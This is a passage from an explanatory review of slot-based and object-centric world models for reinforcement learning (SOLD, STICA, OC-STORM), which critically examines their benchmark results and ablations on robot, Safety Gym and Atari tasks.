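SOLD differs from DreamerV3 in two ways besides the slots. First, SOLD trains its slots only to reconstruct images, because the dynamics loss updates only the transformer and the reward loss updates only the reward predictor. In DreamerV3, the reward and dynamics losses also shape the latent. Second, SOLD's transformer makes deterministic predictions, whereas DreamerV3 samples its next latent from a distribution.

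### From slots to actions

The actor, the critic and the reward predictor each have their own aggregator, which Mosbach and colleagues call a Slot Aggregation Transformer. Unlike DreamerV3, SOLD has no memory vector, so the aggregator takes the whole history of slots as input. For each time step, SOLD adds one output token, a vector that collects the answer, and four register tokens for scratch space. A small network turns the output token into an action, a value or a reward.

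The aggregator reduces each attention score by a penalty that grows with the slot's age, so recent frames get more weight by default. If the penalty were 0.1 per step, a slot from 15 steps ago would get about a fifth of the weight of an equally good match in the current frame ($e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$). A strong enough match can overcome the penalty. In one Push episode, the actor attended to a goal marker that had been hidden for 15 steps.

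SOLD uses the same imagination horizon and form of critic target as DreamerV3, but it trains the actor differently. Its actor loss contains the imagined return itself, so the gradient runs back through the predicted rewards and slots to the actions. An error in the predicted slots can therefore distort both the estimate of how good an action was and the direction in which the actor is trained to change it.

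### Eight tasks for a robot arm

The arm stands next to a table. The agent controls it with four numbers, three for the direction of movement and one for the gripper. In Reach, the agent has to move the gripper to one of several spheres. In Push, it has to slide one of several cubes to a goal on the table. In Pick, the goal can be in the air, so the agent has to grasp the cube and lift it. The gripper stays closed in Reach and Push.

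Each of these comes in two versions. In the fixed-colour version, called Specific, the target always looks the same and up to four distractors have other colours. The paper describes the target as red, although its pictures of Push and Pick show a green cube and a red sphere that marks the goal. The odd-one-out version, called Distinct, has three to five objects, and the target is the one whose colour differs from the rest.

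Reach has two further versions. In Reach-Relative, the target is the reddest sphere, so a sphere that is the target in one scene may be a distractor in another. Reach-Groups has five spheres, and the target is the one whose colour appears only once, such as a green sphere among two red and two blue ones.

Unlike the 2D tasks of Yoon and colleagues, these tasks give a reward at every step. In Reach it is $e^{-20d}$, where $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the target in metres. This gives 1 at the target, 0.37 at 5 centimetres and 0.02 at 20 centimetres. The reward in Push and Pick is

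$$r = 0.9\,e^{-20\,d_{\text{goal}}} + 0.1\,e^{-10\,d_{\text{cube}}}$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance from the target cube to its goal and $d_{\text{cube}}$ is the distance from the gripper to the target cube. The agent thus earns a little for approaching the right cube before it has moved anything. An episode succeeds if the gripper in Reach, or the cube in Push and Pick, is within 5 centimetres of its goal at the last time step.

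### Scores with a fixed target colour

Mosbach and colleagues compared SOLD with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, both of which have unstructured latents. TD-MPC2 trains its latent to predict rewards and values, not to reconstruct images, and it searches through possible action sequences each time it acts. They also tested SOLD with an ordinary convolutional encoder instead of slots. The tables give mean success rates in per cent and standard deviations over three seeds.

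| Fixed-colour tasks | SOLD | SOLD without slots | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 97.9 ± 0 | 83.2 ± 2 | 87.4 ± 1 | 97.6 ± 0 |
| Reach-Relative | 91.1 ± 2 | 39.2 ± 3 | 45.6 ± 6 | 79.1 ± 1 |
| Push | 82.8 ± 2 | 75.2 ± 2 | 97.1 ± 1 | 72.7 ± 3 |
| Pick | 85.8 ± 7 | 22.9 ± 11 | 96.7 ± 1 | 87.6 ± 2 |
| Average | 89.4 | 55.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 |

SOLD has the highest average, but DreamerV3 wins both tasks in which the robot has to move a cube, by 14.3 points on Push and 10.9 on Pick. TD-MPC2 also scores slightly higher than SOLD on Pick, and it ties with SOLD on Reach.

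SOLD's lead in the average comes from Reach-Relative. The paper groups this task with those that mainly test robot control, but it is a relational task because the agent has to compare the spheres to find the reddest. DreamerV3 averages (87.4 + 45.6 + 97.1 + 96.7) / 4 = 81.7 over all four tasks, which puts it third. Over the three tasks that require no comparison, it averages (87.4 + 97.1 + 96.7) / 3 = 93.7 and ranks first, ahead of SOLD at (97.9 + 82.8 + 85.8) / 3 = 88.8 and TD-MPC2 at 86.0.

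In a plain-language summary of the paper, Mosbach and colleagues write that SOLD "masters the required skills faster and more reliably than today's best methods". When the colour is fixed, the final scores on Push and Pick don't support "more reliably". The evidence for "faster" is the learning curves, in which SOLD stays ahead of both rivals on every task except plain Reach, even counting pretraining frames. Those curves show total reward instead of success. An agent that quickly moves the cube towards the goal collects a lot of reward, even if the cube ends up 6 centimetres away and the episode counts as a failure. SOLD may therefore learn Push and Pick sooner than its rivals but finish them less precisely.

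### Scores on odd-one-out tasks

| Odd-one-out tasks | SOLD | SOLD without slots | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 91.8 ± 1 | 11.3 ± 1 | 14.6 ± 6 | 31.4 ± 3 |
| Reach-Groups | 69.6 ± 2 | 5.1 ± 1 | 13.9 ± 2 | 15.7 ± 2 |
| Push | 80.6 ± 5 | 10.5 ± 1 | 70.0 ± 5 | 12.2 ± 5 |
| Pick | 56.4 ± 25 | 0.7 ± 0 | 33.9 ± 36 | 9.8 ± 1 |
| Average | 74.6 | 6.9 | 33.1 | 17.3 |

SOLD's average is more than twice DreamerV3's, and most of the difference comes from the two Reach tasks. An agent that always went to a random sphere would succeed 20% of the time on Reach-Groups, and about 26% of the time on Reach if three, four and five objects were equally common. DreamerV3 does worse than random choice on both tasks. TD-MPC2 does only slightly better than random choice on Reach and worse on Reach-Groups.

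The Push result is harder to explain. DreamerV3 succeeds in 70% of episodes there, even though it has to find the odd-coloured object, as in Reach, and then move it. An unstructured latent can evidently learn to pick out the odd object, so DreamerV3's failure on Reach doesn't show that such a latent can't represent the comparison. Training length is an unlikely reason for the failure, because Reach-Groups ran for more episodes than Push. Mosbach and colleagues don't explain the contrast.

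The results on Pick are too noisy to rank the two agents. SOLD leads by 22.5 points, but with three seeds each, the standard error of that difference is about 25 points. DreamerV3's mean is 33.9 with a standard deviation of 36, which suggests that some runs learned the task and others made little progress.

The two tables also show how much worse each agent does when it has to work out which object is the target. On Push, SOLD drops only from 82.8 to 80.6, while DreamerV3 drops from 97.1 to 70.0. SOLD fails nearly as often on Push when the target is obvious, so most of its failures there probably come from moving the cube. On Reach, where there is nothing to move, SOLD drops from 97.9 to 91.8 and DreamerV3 from 87.4 to 14.6.

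On the fixed-colour tasks, the interpretability tax relative to the better unstructured agent is 14.3 points on Push, 10.9 on Pick and about zero on Reach. On the five relational tasks, it ranges from −10.6 on Push to −60.4 on Reach. However, these figures compare whole agents, and SOLD and DreamerV3 differ in much more than their latents.

### What happens without the slots

Mosbach and colleagues built a version of SOLD without slots and tried to keep the rest of the agent the same. They replaced SAVi with a convolutional autoencoder, which compresses each frame into a single vector of 512 numbers and reconstructs the frame from it. To compensate, they widened the actor, the critic and the dynamics model, which made this version about five times as large as SOLD. It still scored worse on all eight tasks. It averaged 55.1 on the tasks with a fixed colour, compared with 89.4 for SOLD, and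 6.9 on the odd-one-out tasks, compared with 74.6.

SOLD's transformers, its access to the whole history and its way of training the actor are not enough to explain its success, because the version without slots has all three and does no better than guessing on the odd-one-out tasks. That version represents each frame as a single vector, so its aggregator can compare frames with each other but can't compare the objects within a frame.

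The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of objects, however, because it also replaces several vectors with one. A fairer test would give the transformers a grid of image regions, as Yoon and colleagues did. The amount of information changes too. In one example from Push, SOLD used eight slots of 128 numbers each, or 1,024 numbers per frame, twice what the single vector holds. Mosbach and colleagues also don't say whether the convolutional encoder got the same pretraining as SAVi.

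The version without slots is also a poor proxy for other unstructured world models. On fixed-colour Pick, it succeeds in 22.9% of episodes and DreamerV3 in 96.7%, although both use an unstructured latent. Most of SOLD's design exists to handle sets of slots, so it may work badly with a single vector. SOLD leads the version without slots by 34 points on the fixed-colour tasks, but it leads DreamerV3 by only 8 points.

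The ablation suggests that the interpretability tax on Push and Pick comes from parts of SOLD other than its slots. Without slots, SOLD falls from 82.8 to 75.2 on fixed-colour Push, where it loses to DreamerV3, and it falls much further on Pick. If slots caused the loss to DreamerV3, removing them should have helped. One possible cause is SOLD's deterministic predictions. When a gripper pushes a cube off-centre, a small difference in the point of contact can turn the cube one way or the other, and a model trained on squared error tends to predict something in between. The paper does not test this explanation. Slots may still hurt performance in a way that the weakness of the convolutional version hides.

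### Why a frozen encoder loses the lifted block

SAVi is pretrained on frames from a robot arm that moves at random and almost never picks up a cube. These frames show many cubes on the table and hardly any in the air, while a successful Pick agent sees cubes in the air in nearly every episode. Mosbach and colleagues compared a frozen SAVi with one that kept training alongside the agent.

With the frozen encoder, the green target cube dissolves in the reconstructed image as the gripper lifts it. In an odd-one-out example, the gripper lifts a blue cube, and the frozen model confuses it with the robot arm, which has blue parts, and reconstructs a piece of arm between the gripper's fingers. The decoder has learned from its training images that blue things above the table belong to the arm. With the fine-tuned encoder, which uses about a third of the pretraining learning rate, the model reconstructs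 both scenes accurately.

The dynamics model learns to predict the encoder's slots, so if the cube disappears from the slots whenever the robot lifts it, the model learns that lifting makes cubes disappear. The reward predictor then can't use the cube's distance to the goal, and the actor has little reason to lift anything in imagination. In the first version of the paper, from October 2024, Mosbach and colleagues wrote that the dissolving block makes it harder for the agent to discover such behaviour. However, their evidence consists of reconstructed images, and they give no success rate for SOLD with a frozen encoder, so the damage to control is plausible but unmeasured.

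The result helps explain why frozen slots worked so well for Yoon and colleagues, whose randomly generated pretraining scenes already covered the arrangements that a good policy would reach. To get the same coverage for a robot, someone would have to place cubes in mid-air in the simulator or collect frames from an agent that can already lift them. Fine-tuning avoids this by letting the agent gather the missing images as it improves, but the agent must first lift a cube by accident a few times.

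### Tasks not built around objects

Mosbach and colleagues also ran SOLD on four tasks from two standard benchmarks. Two of the tasks, pressing a button and hammering in a nail, come from Meta-World, a collection of robot manipulation tasks with more complicated shapes and textures. SOLD succeeded in 100% of episodes on both. SAVi assigned one slot to the hammer and another to the box with the nail, and it split the robot arm across three. The team ran no other agent on these tasks, so the results show that an agent using slots can handle such scenes, but not whether the slots help. The scenes also consist of a few separate objects, although they weren't designed to test object-centric models.

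The other two tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite (DM-Control), where the highest possible return is 1,000. In Cartpole-Balance the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in Finger-Spin it flicks a hinged object to keep it turning. The team again ran no other agent, but DreamerV3's developers have published returns on both tasks for two versions of their agent.

| Agent | Cartpole-Balance | Finger-Spin |
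|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 497 | 645 |
| DreamerV3, earlier version | 996 | 819 |
| DreamerV3, later version | 993 | 589 |

The settings differ. DreamerV3 trained for 1 million environment steps and repeated each action twice, while Mosbach and colleagues give neither the number of steps nor the action repeat for SOLD on these tasks. On Finger-Spin, SOLD's return lies between those of the two DreamerV3 versions, so the comparison is inconclusive. On Cartpole-Balance, SOLD's return is half of DreamerV3's and about the same as PPO's, which was 516 in the later DreamerV3 experiments. Different settings are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because several older agents also solve this task almost perfectly.

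SAVi separates the cart and pole cleanly from the background, and the predicted frames look accurate, so poor segmentation isn't an obvious cause either. But SAVi puts the cart, the pole and their shadow into a single slot. SOLD then represents everything outside the background with one vector, much like an unstructured latent, and relational attention has almost no separate objects to relate.

Mosbach and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that SOLD "struggles to match [DreamerV3's] performance on simpler tasks like Cartpole-Balance". They attributed this to SOLD's deterministic predictions, because small differences between action sequences can lead to very different outcomes over a long horizon. The final version omits this sentence and only mentions highly stochastic environments as future work. If the explanation is right, the low score comes from a choice in SOLD's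 dynamics model rather than from its use of slots, since a slot model can also predict a distribution over futures. Testing this would require rerunning SOLD on Cartpole-Balance with stochastic predictions.

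## STICA, a slot world model trained from scratch

SOLD's encoder trains on about a million frames of random movement before the agent starts on its task. STICA instead learns its slots without labels from the frames it collects while learning the task. Nishimoto and Matsubara, whose paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, present it as the first agent with a world model to do this. They started from TWM, a world model that uses a transformer to predict an unstructured latent, and added slots and new policy and value networks, so TWM is a closer baseline than DreamerV3.

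### Learning slots during play

STICA runs slot attention with five slots on each frame. Each slot sets the probabilities for 16 categorical variables with 8 codes each, and the model samples one code per variable, so each slot's latent is like a small version of DreamerV2's. The transformer predicts a distribution over each slot's next codes, so STICA, unlike SOLD, can represent several possible futures.

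To redraw the image, the decoder combines the slots' pictures with one more picture, which comes from a learned background vector. This vector is the same for every frame. STICA fixes the background's mask score at 0 for every pixel, while each slot $k$ outputs its own score $m_k$. The background's share of a pixel is then

$$M_{BG} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{5} e^{m_k}}$$

If all five slots score −3 at a pixel, the background supplies 80% of its colour. If one slot's score rises to 3, that slot supplies 94% and the background 5%. The background vector can't change, so it can only learn what looks similar in every frame, such as the robot's own body. This leaves the slots free to represent everything else. A fixed background vector would probably help less in a game with scrolling scenery.

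Slot attention returns objects in a random order, so a loss that compared slots by index could penalize a perfect prediction. STICA therefore reorders the slots before computing the loss, so that the predicted and extracted slots match as closely as possible.

SOLD relies on SAVi to keep each object in the same slot. This is harder when the camera is mounted on a moving robot, because objects leave the view and new ones appear. In STICA, each slot has access to the past of all the slots, so an object can change slots without losing its history. In one imagined sequence, a purple cube leaves the frame as the robot turns and reappears when the robot turns back.

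### Attention that plays down irrelevant slots

The policy and value networks are separate transformers. Each takes as input the current frame's slots and one extra token, which is used to produce the network's output. The policy has no memory of its own, whereas DreamerV3's actor also receives the memory vector.

A small network gives each slot $j$ a relevance score $p_j$ between 0 and 1, which changes the attention weights as follows:

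$$\text{weights} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(QK^\top/\sqrt{d}\big) \odot R\Big)$$

The softmax term is ordinary attention, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and Norm rescales each row to sum to one. $R$ holds a multiplier for each pair of tokens. When the answer token attends to slot $j$, the multiplier is $p_j$. When slot $i$ attends to slot $j$, it is $p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$, which is large if both slots are relevant or both are irrelevant. Irrelevant slots therefore have little influence on the answer, either directly or through relevant ones.

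For example, suppose the answer token's attention weights are 0.25 each for itself and for the slots representing a green button, a cube and the horizon, and those slots have relevance scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. After rescaling, the weights are 0.40 for the token itself, 0.36 for the button, 0.20 for the cube and 0.04 for the horizon.

Nishimoto and Matsubara call $p_j$ a causality score and the mechanism causal attention, but by "causal" they mean dependency between tokens, not causal inference. The model learns the scores through ordinary training, and no step removes an object to see whether the outcome changes. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues reuse the mechanism in COMET, a planning agent, and say the scores should be read as learned relevance weights (*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2026).

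### Safety Gym through the robot's camera

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot drives across a cluttered floor. Nishimoto and Matsubara gave the agent only a 64 by 64 image from the robot's camera, so the agent often can't see its target. In the Goal tasks, it has to reach a green cylinder, which moves somewhere else once the robot gets there. In the Button tasks, it has to press a green button among yellow ones while cubes move around. The pressed button then turns yellow and another becomes the target. The Point robot has separate controls for turning and driving, while the Car robot has to coordinate two wheels. Level 2 has more objects than level 1.

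Safety Gym was designed to test whether agents avoid hazards, and it counts penalties separately from rewards. Nishimoto and Matsubara report only the rewards, which the robot gets for approaching and reaching targets. The agent therefore loses no reward by driving through a hazard zone, and pressing a wrong button only wastes time. The target is also always green, so the agent can identify it without comparing objects. These tasks test slots under clutter, movement and a partial view, but they aren't relational.

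The table gives the mean return per episode over three runs.

| Task | STICA | DreamerV3 | TWM | TD-MPC2 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 13.63 | 19.13 | 9.89 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.64 | 13.64 | 8.87 | 6.50 | 4.43 |
| CarGoal1 | 17.09 | 16.32 | 16.89 | 2.57 | 3.15 |
| CarGoal2 | 18.27 | 15.30 | 17.25 | 1.24 | 1.46 |
| PointButton1 | 11.52 | 4.01 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 4.94 |
| PointButton2 | 5.97 | 4.16 | 0.23 | 4.84 | 3.78 |
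| CarButton1 | 9.65 | 5.20 | 3.79 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| CarButton2 | 9.25 | 3.87 | 7.40 | 0.48 | 1.51 |
| Average | 12.38 | 10.20 | 8.39 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

STICA's lead over DreamerV3 comes entirely from the Button tasks, where it averages 9.1 to DreamerV3's 4.3. On the four Goal tasks, DreamerV3 is slightly ahead, 16.1 to 15.7. DreamerV3 clearly outperforms STICA on PointGoal1. Nishimoto and Matsubara suggest that an unstructured latent may be enough there because the objects are fewer and less diverse.

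The other Goal scores partly support this. With more objects, DreamerV3 drops from 19.13 to 13.64 with the Point robot and from 16.32 to 15.30 with the Car, while STICA holds steady or improves. But STICA's return halves between PointButton1 and PointButton2, while DreamerV3's barely changes. STICA's drop may occur because level 2 more often puts more than five objects in view, so some have to share a slot.

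STICA scores 5.5 points below the best unstructured agent on PointGoal1, matches it on PointGoal2 and beats it on the other six tasks, though by more than 2 points only on PointButton1 (6.6) and CarButton1 (4.5). This comparison slightly favours the unstructured side because it uses the best of four agents on each task. Model size doesn't explain STICA's lead over DreamerV3, which had 50 million parameters to STICA's 35 million. TD-MPC2, however, had only 5 million, its default for single tasks.

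STICA trained for only 100,000 environment steps. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) tested LAMBDA, an agent with an unstructured world model, on some of the same tasks, also with 64 by 64 first-person images. LAMBDA trained for 1 million steps on PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1 and for 2 million on PointButton1. The STICA results therefore cover only early learning, and an unstructured agent might catch up with more training.

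STICA trained on few steps, but training took about five days on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. LAMBDA needed about 18 hours for 1 million steps on an older consumer card. The agents also differ in how often they update their networks, so the gap in training time doesn't show how much computing the slots alone add.

### Fixed-view tasks on a small budget

Nishimoto and Matsubara also ran STICA on three of the five tasks that Yoon and colleagues designed, in which a fixed camera shows every object. The table gives final success rates, again over three runs.

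| Task | STICA | DreamerV3 | TWM | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Goal | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.727 | not run |
| Object Interaction | 0.333 | 0.156 | 0.080 | not run |
| Object Reaching | 0.867 | 0.697 | 0.772 | 0.590 |

On Object Goal, STICA and TWM are effectively tied. STICA's largest relative gain is on Object Interaction, where it still fails in two thirds of episodes.

The best PPO agents of Yoon and colleagues scored far higher on the two 2D tasks, but they trained for twenty times as many steps, and SLATE was also pretrained. The difference in scores is therefore weak evidence on whether pretrained slots are better than slots learned from scratch. DreamerV3's 0.156 on Object Interaction is also not the limit for unstructured agents, since the CNN agent reached 0.784 with more steps.

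Nishimoto and Matsubara attribute the gain on Object Interaction to the combination of the slot world model and the value network that reads the slots. But after 2 million steps, COMET does only about as well as its rivals on that task. Vakhitov and colleagues suggest that pushing involves longer chains of cause and effect than the relevance scores capture. Both results could hold if slots speed up early learning without raising the final score. COMET also uses a frozen encoder and searches ahead before each action, so it differs from STICA in more than training length.

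Nishimoto and Matsubara did not test STICA on the two comparison tasks because, they explain, these tasks don't fit the motivation for its attention mechanism. That is understandable, since an agent looking for the odd one out needs to consider every object. But slots had given Yoon and colleagues their largest gains on these tasks, and COMET, which has the same attention mechanism as STICA, learned both faster than its rivals and reached a higher final success rate. These may therefore be the tasks that would have suited STICA best.

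### Where the gain comes from

In the ablation, Nishimoto and Matsubara turn TWM into STICA one part at a time and measure how the return changes on PointButton1 and CarButton1, the two tasks on which STICA has its largest leads. They plot the intermediate versions as learning curves and describe the differences in words.

| Part added | Effect on return |
|---|---|
| None (TWM) | 2.79 on PointButton1, 3.79 on CarButton1 |
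| Slots in the world model | Marginal gain |
| Transformer policy and value networks that read the slots | Noticeable gain |
| Background vector | Modest gain |
| Relevance scores in the attention (full STICA) | Substantial gain, to 11.52 and 9.65 |

The total improvement is 8.7 points on PointButton1 and 5.9 on CarButton1, and most of it comes with the changes to the policy and value networks. The object-centric world model alone adds little. If slots helped mainly by making imagined sequences more accurate, we would expect the world model alone to add more.

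But the order of the steps matters. TWM's policy and value networks were built for a single latent and may make poor use of five slots in no fixed order. Yoon and colleagues found that SLATE's slots were almost useless on comparison tasks until a transformer processed them. The first step's marginal effect could therefore mean that slots help little when the policy can't process them. The relevance scores, in turn, apply to whole tokens, so they can separate a button from the floor only if the two are in different tokens.

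Nishimoto and Matsubara write that STICA without object-centric representations is effectively TWM. However, TWM also lacks STICA's transformer policy and relevance scores. The ablation has no version that removes only the slots, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on them.

### A similar policy network without objects

The vectors that a transformer policy needs as input don't have to represent objects. *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens* (Agarwal, Andrews and Kahou, 2024) introduces an agent called DART that converts each image into a set of discrete tokens without dividing it into objects. One transformer predicts the next tokens and another serves as the policy. As in STICA, the policy uses an extra token to produce its answer. DART passes that token's output to the next time step as memory.

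An earlier agent, IRIS, also has a transformer world model over image tokens, but its policy is a convolutional and recurrent network that takes reconstructed images as input. DART beat IRIS on 18 of the 26 Atari100k games and raised the median human-normalized score from 0.289 to 0.790. The mean fell slightly, from 1.046 to 1.022, so the benefit was uneven. Still, an agent without object representations can benefit from a policy network much like STICA's.

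Unlike slots, image tokens need location labels, and without them DART's score in Boxing fell from 83.0 to 3.9. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that DART does better than DreamerV3 in games with many enemies to track, such as Alien and Seaquest. The scores support this for Seaquest, where DART scored 896 and DreamerV3 618, but in Alien the two were nearly equal, at 962 and 959.

STICA has not been compared on the two Button tasks with a version of TWM that has located image tokens, a transformer policy and relevance scores. A relevance score could pick out the part of the image that contains the green button, much as it picks out the button's slot. This is plausible because the region-based agents of Yoon and colleagues, though they failed the comparison tasks, did well on Object Goal, where the target always looks the same, as it does in Safety Gym. If the modified TWM matched STICA,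 the slots would make the latent easier to read on these tasks but wouldn't be responsible for the higher return.

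## OC-STORM on Atari and Hollow Knight

STICA learned its slots without labels, but only in scenes made of plain coloured shapes. Earlier attempts to find objects without labels in Atari games had worked poorly. In *Binding Actions to Objects in World Models*, Biza, Platt and colleagues (2022) trained an older slot model on Pong and Space Invaders and measured how much its slots duplicated each other, with 1 meaning that all slots hold the same information. The Atari models scored between 0.67 and 0.87, while a model that separated the objects in a simple grid world scored 0.08. Biza and colleagues suspect that the Atari models had too little information to separate the objects, because the player's actions directly affect only one object in these games.

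OC-STORM uses human help to avoid the problem. A person outlines the important objects in a few frames, and a pretrained segmenter finds them in all the others. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Objects Matter*, and the final version appeared at ICLR in 2026 as *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They added object vectors to STORM, an unstructured world model similar to DreamerV3 but with a transformer in place of the recurrent network. They also added them to DreamerV3 itself.

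### What a pixel loss overlooks

STORM also learns its latent by reconstructing the image, so it shares DreamerV3's trouble with tiny objects. A one-pixel ball makes up only 0.02% of a 64 by 64 image. Elaborate scenery makes the problem worse. Hollow Knight, a 2017 action game, has detailed, moving backgrounds. In one frame shown by Zhang and colleagues, STORM reconstructs the large background areas accurately but misses the player's character and the boss.

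OC-STORM gives each outlined object a vector of 2,048 numbers with its own reconstruction loss. A small ball's vector is as long as the vector for a boss that fills a quarter of the screen, so the model can't ignore the ball without raising its loss.

### From a few outlines to object vectors

The segmenter is Cutie, a network that follows objects through a video given a few outlined examples. Zhang and colleagues outlined objects in six frames for each Atari game, twelve for each Hollow Knight boss and six for each task in Meta-World, the robot benchmark also used for SOLD. Whoever draws the outlines also decides which objects matter, such as the two paddles and the ball in Pong. Zhang and colleagues compare this to telling a new player some of the rules. They first tried SAM, a general-purpose segmenter, without examples. It roughly separated the objects in Hollow Knight, but its segments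 often didn't correspond to meaningful units.

At each time step, OC-STORM does the following:

1. Cutie takes the frame and returns one vector for each object, which summarizes its appearance and position. If Cutie loses an object, the vector becomes all zeros.
2. An encoder turns each object vector into 16 categorical variables with 16 codes each. A separate convolutional encoder turns the whole image into 32 variables with 32 codes each, as in STORM.
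3. A transformer treats the image latent as one more object. Each object reads its own past and the other objects at the same time step, and the model predicts everyone's next codes, the reward and whether the episode ends.
4. The actor and the critic, two plain MLPs, take all the latents and transformer outputs joined end to end.

The last step would work badly with slots, because slots have no fixed order. In OC-STORM, the outlines set the order, so the ball in Pong always occupies the same part of the input. The policy therefore needs no aggregator, although the reward predictor still has one.

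Zhang and colleagues tested whether the vectors encode objects' positions by training a decoder to redraw frames of Boxing using only the two boxers' vectors. The decoder placed both boxers correctly in frames it was not trained on.

Cutie also has higher-resolution input than the image encoder. It receives Atari frames enlarged to 420 by 320 pixels, while the encoder receives them shrunk to 64 by 64. Some of OC-STORM's advantage may therefore come from resolution rather than from objects. Training STORM on higher-resolution images would test this, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such input would require much more computation.

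### Scores relative to a human player

Atari games use different point scales, so the human-normalized score sets random play at 0% and a professional human tester at 100% in every game. In Hero, the player flies through a mine to rescue trapped miners, avoiding or blasting walls. The reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* are 1,027 for random play and 30,826 for the human. STORM scored 11,434, a human-normalized score of (11,434 − 1,027) / (30,826 − 1,027) = 34.9%. OC-STORM scored 6,441, or 18.2%.

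The conversion makes some games count far more than others. OC-STORM lost 4,993 points in Hero, which lowered its converted score by 17 percentage points. In Krull it gained only 3,192 points, but this raised its converted score by 299 percentage points because the human tester beat random play by just 1,068 points.

### Results on 26 games

Zhang and colleagues trained five agents per game on Atari100k and tested each agent for 20 episodes. The table gives human-normalized scores over all 26 games.

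| World model | Without object vectors | With object vectors |
|---|---|---|
| STORM, mean | 114.2% | 134.8% |
| STORM, median | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| DreamerV3, mean | 106.6% | 119.4% |

Adding the object vectors to STORM raised the score in 18 games and lowered it in 7. Both versions scored zero in Freeway. The next table shows the four games that raised the mean most, the four that lowered it most, and Ms. Pac-Man.

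| Game | STORM | OC-STORM | Normalized | Effect on the mean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 6,522 | 9,715 | 461% → 760% | +11.5 |
| Boxing | 81.2 | 92.2 | 676% → 768% | +3.5 |
| Road Runner | 14,841 | 20,482 | 189% → 261% | +2.8 |
| Breakout | 41.0 | 52.5 | 136% → 176% | +1.5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,490 | 2,401 | 18% → 32% | +0.5 |
| Hero | 11,434 | 6,441 | 35% → 18% | −0.6 |
| Assault | 1,377 | 1,270 | 222% → 202% | −0.8 |
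| James Bond | 408 | 347 | 138% → 116% | −0.9 |
| Gopher | 5,307 | 4,457 | 234% → 195% | −1.5 |

Krull accounts for more than half of the 20.6-point gain. Across the other games, the mean rises from 100.4% to 109.8%. But with DreamerV3, Krull contributes nothing to the 12.8-point gain, so the benefit of object vectors doesn't depend on Krull.

The median is just as fragile because, with 26 games, it is the average of only the 13th and 14th scores. For STORM, these come from Hero and Up N Down. For OC-STORM, Hero ranks lower and Q*bert takes its place with nearly the same score Hero had, so the median barely changes even though scores improved on most games. The average of the middle 14 games is steadier, and it rises from 64% for STORM to 72% for OC-STORM.

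The baseline is also weaker than the original STORM. Zhang and colleagues reran STORM in a lighter configuration, which they needed for fast decisions in Hollow Knight, and used the same one for OC-STORM, so the comparison is a fair test of the object vectors. But the original STORM's published mean is 127% and its median is 58%, so OC-STORM is only 8 points higher on the mean and is 14 points lower on the median.

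### Which games benefit

If object vectors help by directing the model to things it would otherwise miss, they should help most where Cutie can find those things. Zhang and colleagues split the games by whether Cutie finds the relevant objects. Adding object vectors raises the mean score from 147.7% to 186.2% in games where it does, but only from 80.8% to 83.4% in the rest.

Krull distorts this comparison too. The averages imply 13 games in each group, with Krull in the first, where it accounts for 23 of the 38.5 points gained. The first version of the paper grouped the games differently, by whether objects can capture everything a player needs to know, and put Krull among the games where they can't. Under that grouping, with the rerun baseline, the supposedly unsuitable games gain more than the suitable ones, 26 points to 16.

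Without Krull, the two groupings give similar results. Object vectors add about 17 points to the suitable games in the final version and 16 in the first. The unsuitable games gain 3 points in one version and lose 1 in the other. The pattern Zhang and colleagues describe is therefore real, but smaller than in their headline figures.

### Walls, mazes and identical objects

Cutie's vectors describe compact things that a person can outline. The walls of a mine, the paths of a maze and the edge of a map have no single position or appearance, but a policy needs information about their exact layout. In Gopher, the player must fill in the tunnels that a gopher digs towards a row of carrots. Zhang and colleagues outlined only two objects in this game because they had no good way to encode a tunnel as an object.

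Breakout has a similar difficulty. Its brick wall can be outlined as one object, but Cutie's vector hardly changes when a single brick is missing. When the world model received only object vectors, including the wall sometimes lowered the score. Removing the object that the player controls lowered the score much more.

Identical objects cause another kind of failure. Cutie recognizes an object by comparing the frame with remembered examples, so when several things look the same, such as the pellets in Ms. Pac-Man, it may follow the wrong one or merge them into one vector. In Hollow Knight's Mantis Lords fight, it sometimes loses one of two identical opponents. Slots can in principle hold identical objects separately, because they compete for locations in the image.

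OC-STORM keeps the image latent because of these weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues compared agents given only object vectors, only the image, or both. In some games, agents learned faster with the vectors alone, but the combination was the most consistent and helped most in Hollow Knight.

The image latent makes some of OC-STORM's lower scores harder to explain. In Hero, OC-STORM receives the same image as STORM, so the drop can't be due simply to the agent not seeing the walls. The extra object vectors may take up capacity in the shared transformer, or the drop may be partly due to variation between five training runs.

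Keeping the image also makes the agent only partly readable. A person can check whether Cutie is following the ball, but the policy may base its decision on the image latent instead. OC-STORM's mean score is 20.6 points higher than STORM's, so its interpretability tax is negative, but it requires someone to annotate each game and run Cutie on every frame.

### Masks and FOCUS

Cutie also produces a mask marking the pixels each object covers. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of OC-STORM that received these masks instead of the vectors, and it generally did worse. They suggest that shrinking the masks to 64 by 64 made them too coarse. If so, the result is due more to low resolution than to a weakness of masks as a way to represent objects.

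They modelled this version on FOCUS, a world model for robot manipulation, but the resemblance is loose. In FOCUS, as Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2025), in *FOCUS*, describe it, masks are something the model learns to predict, not something it receives. It works as follows:

1. An encoder and a recurrent network produce one latent state for the whole scene, as in DreamerV2.
2. A small network takes this state and a code that names an object, and extracts a latent for that object.
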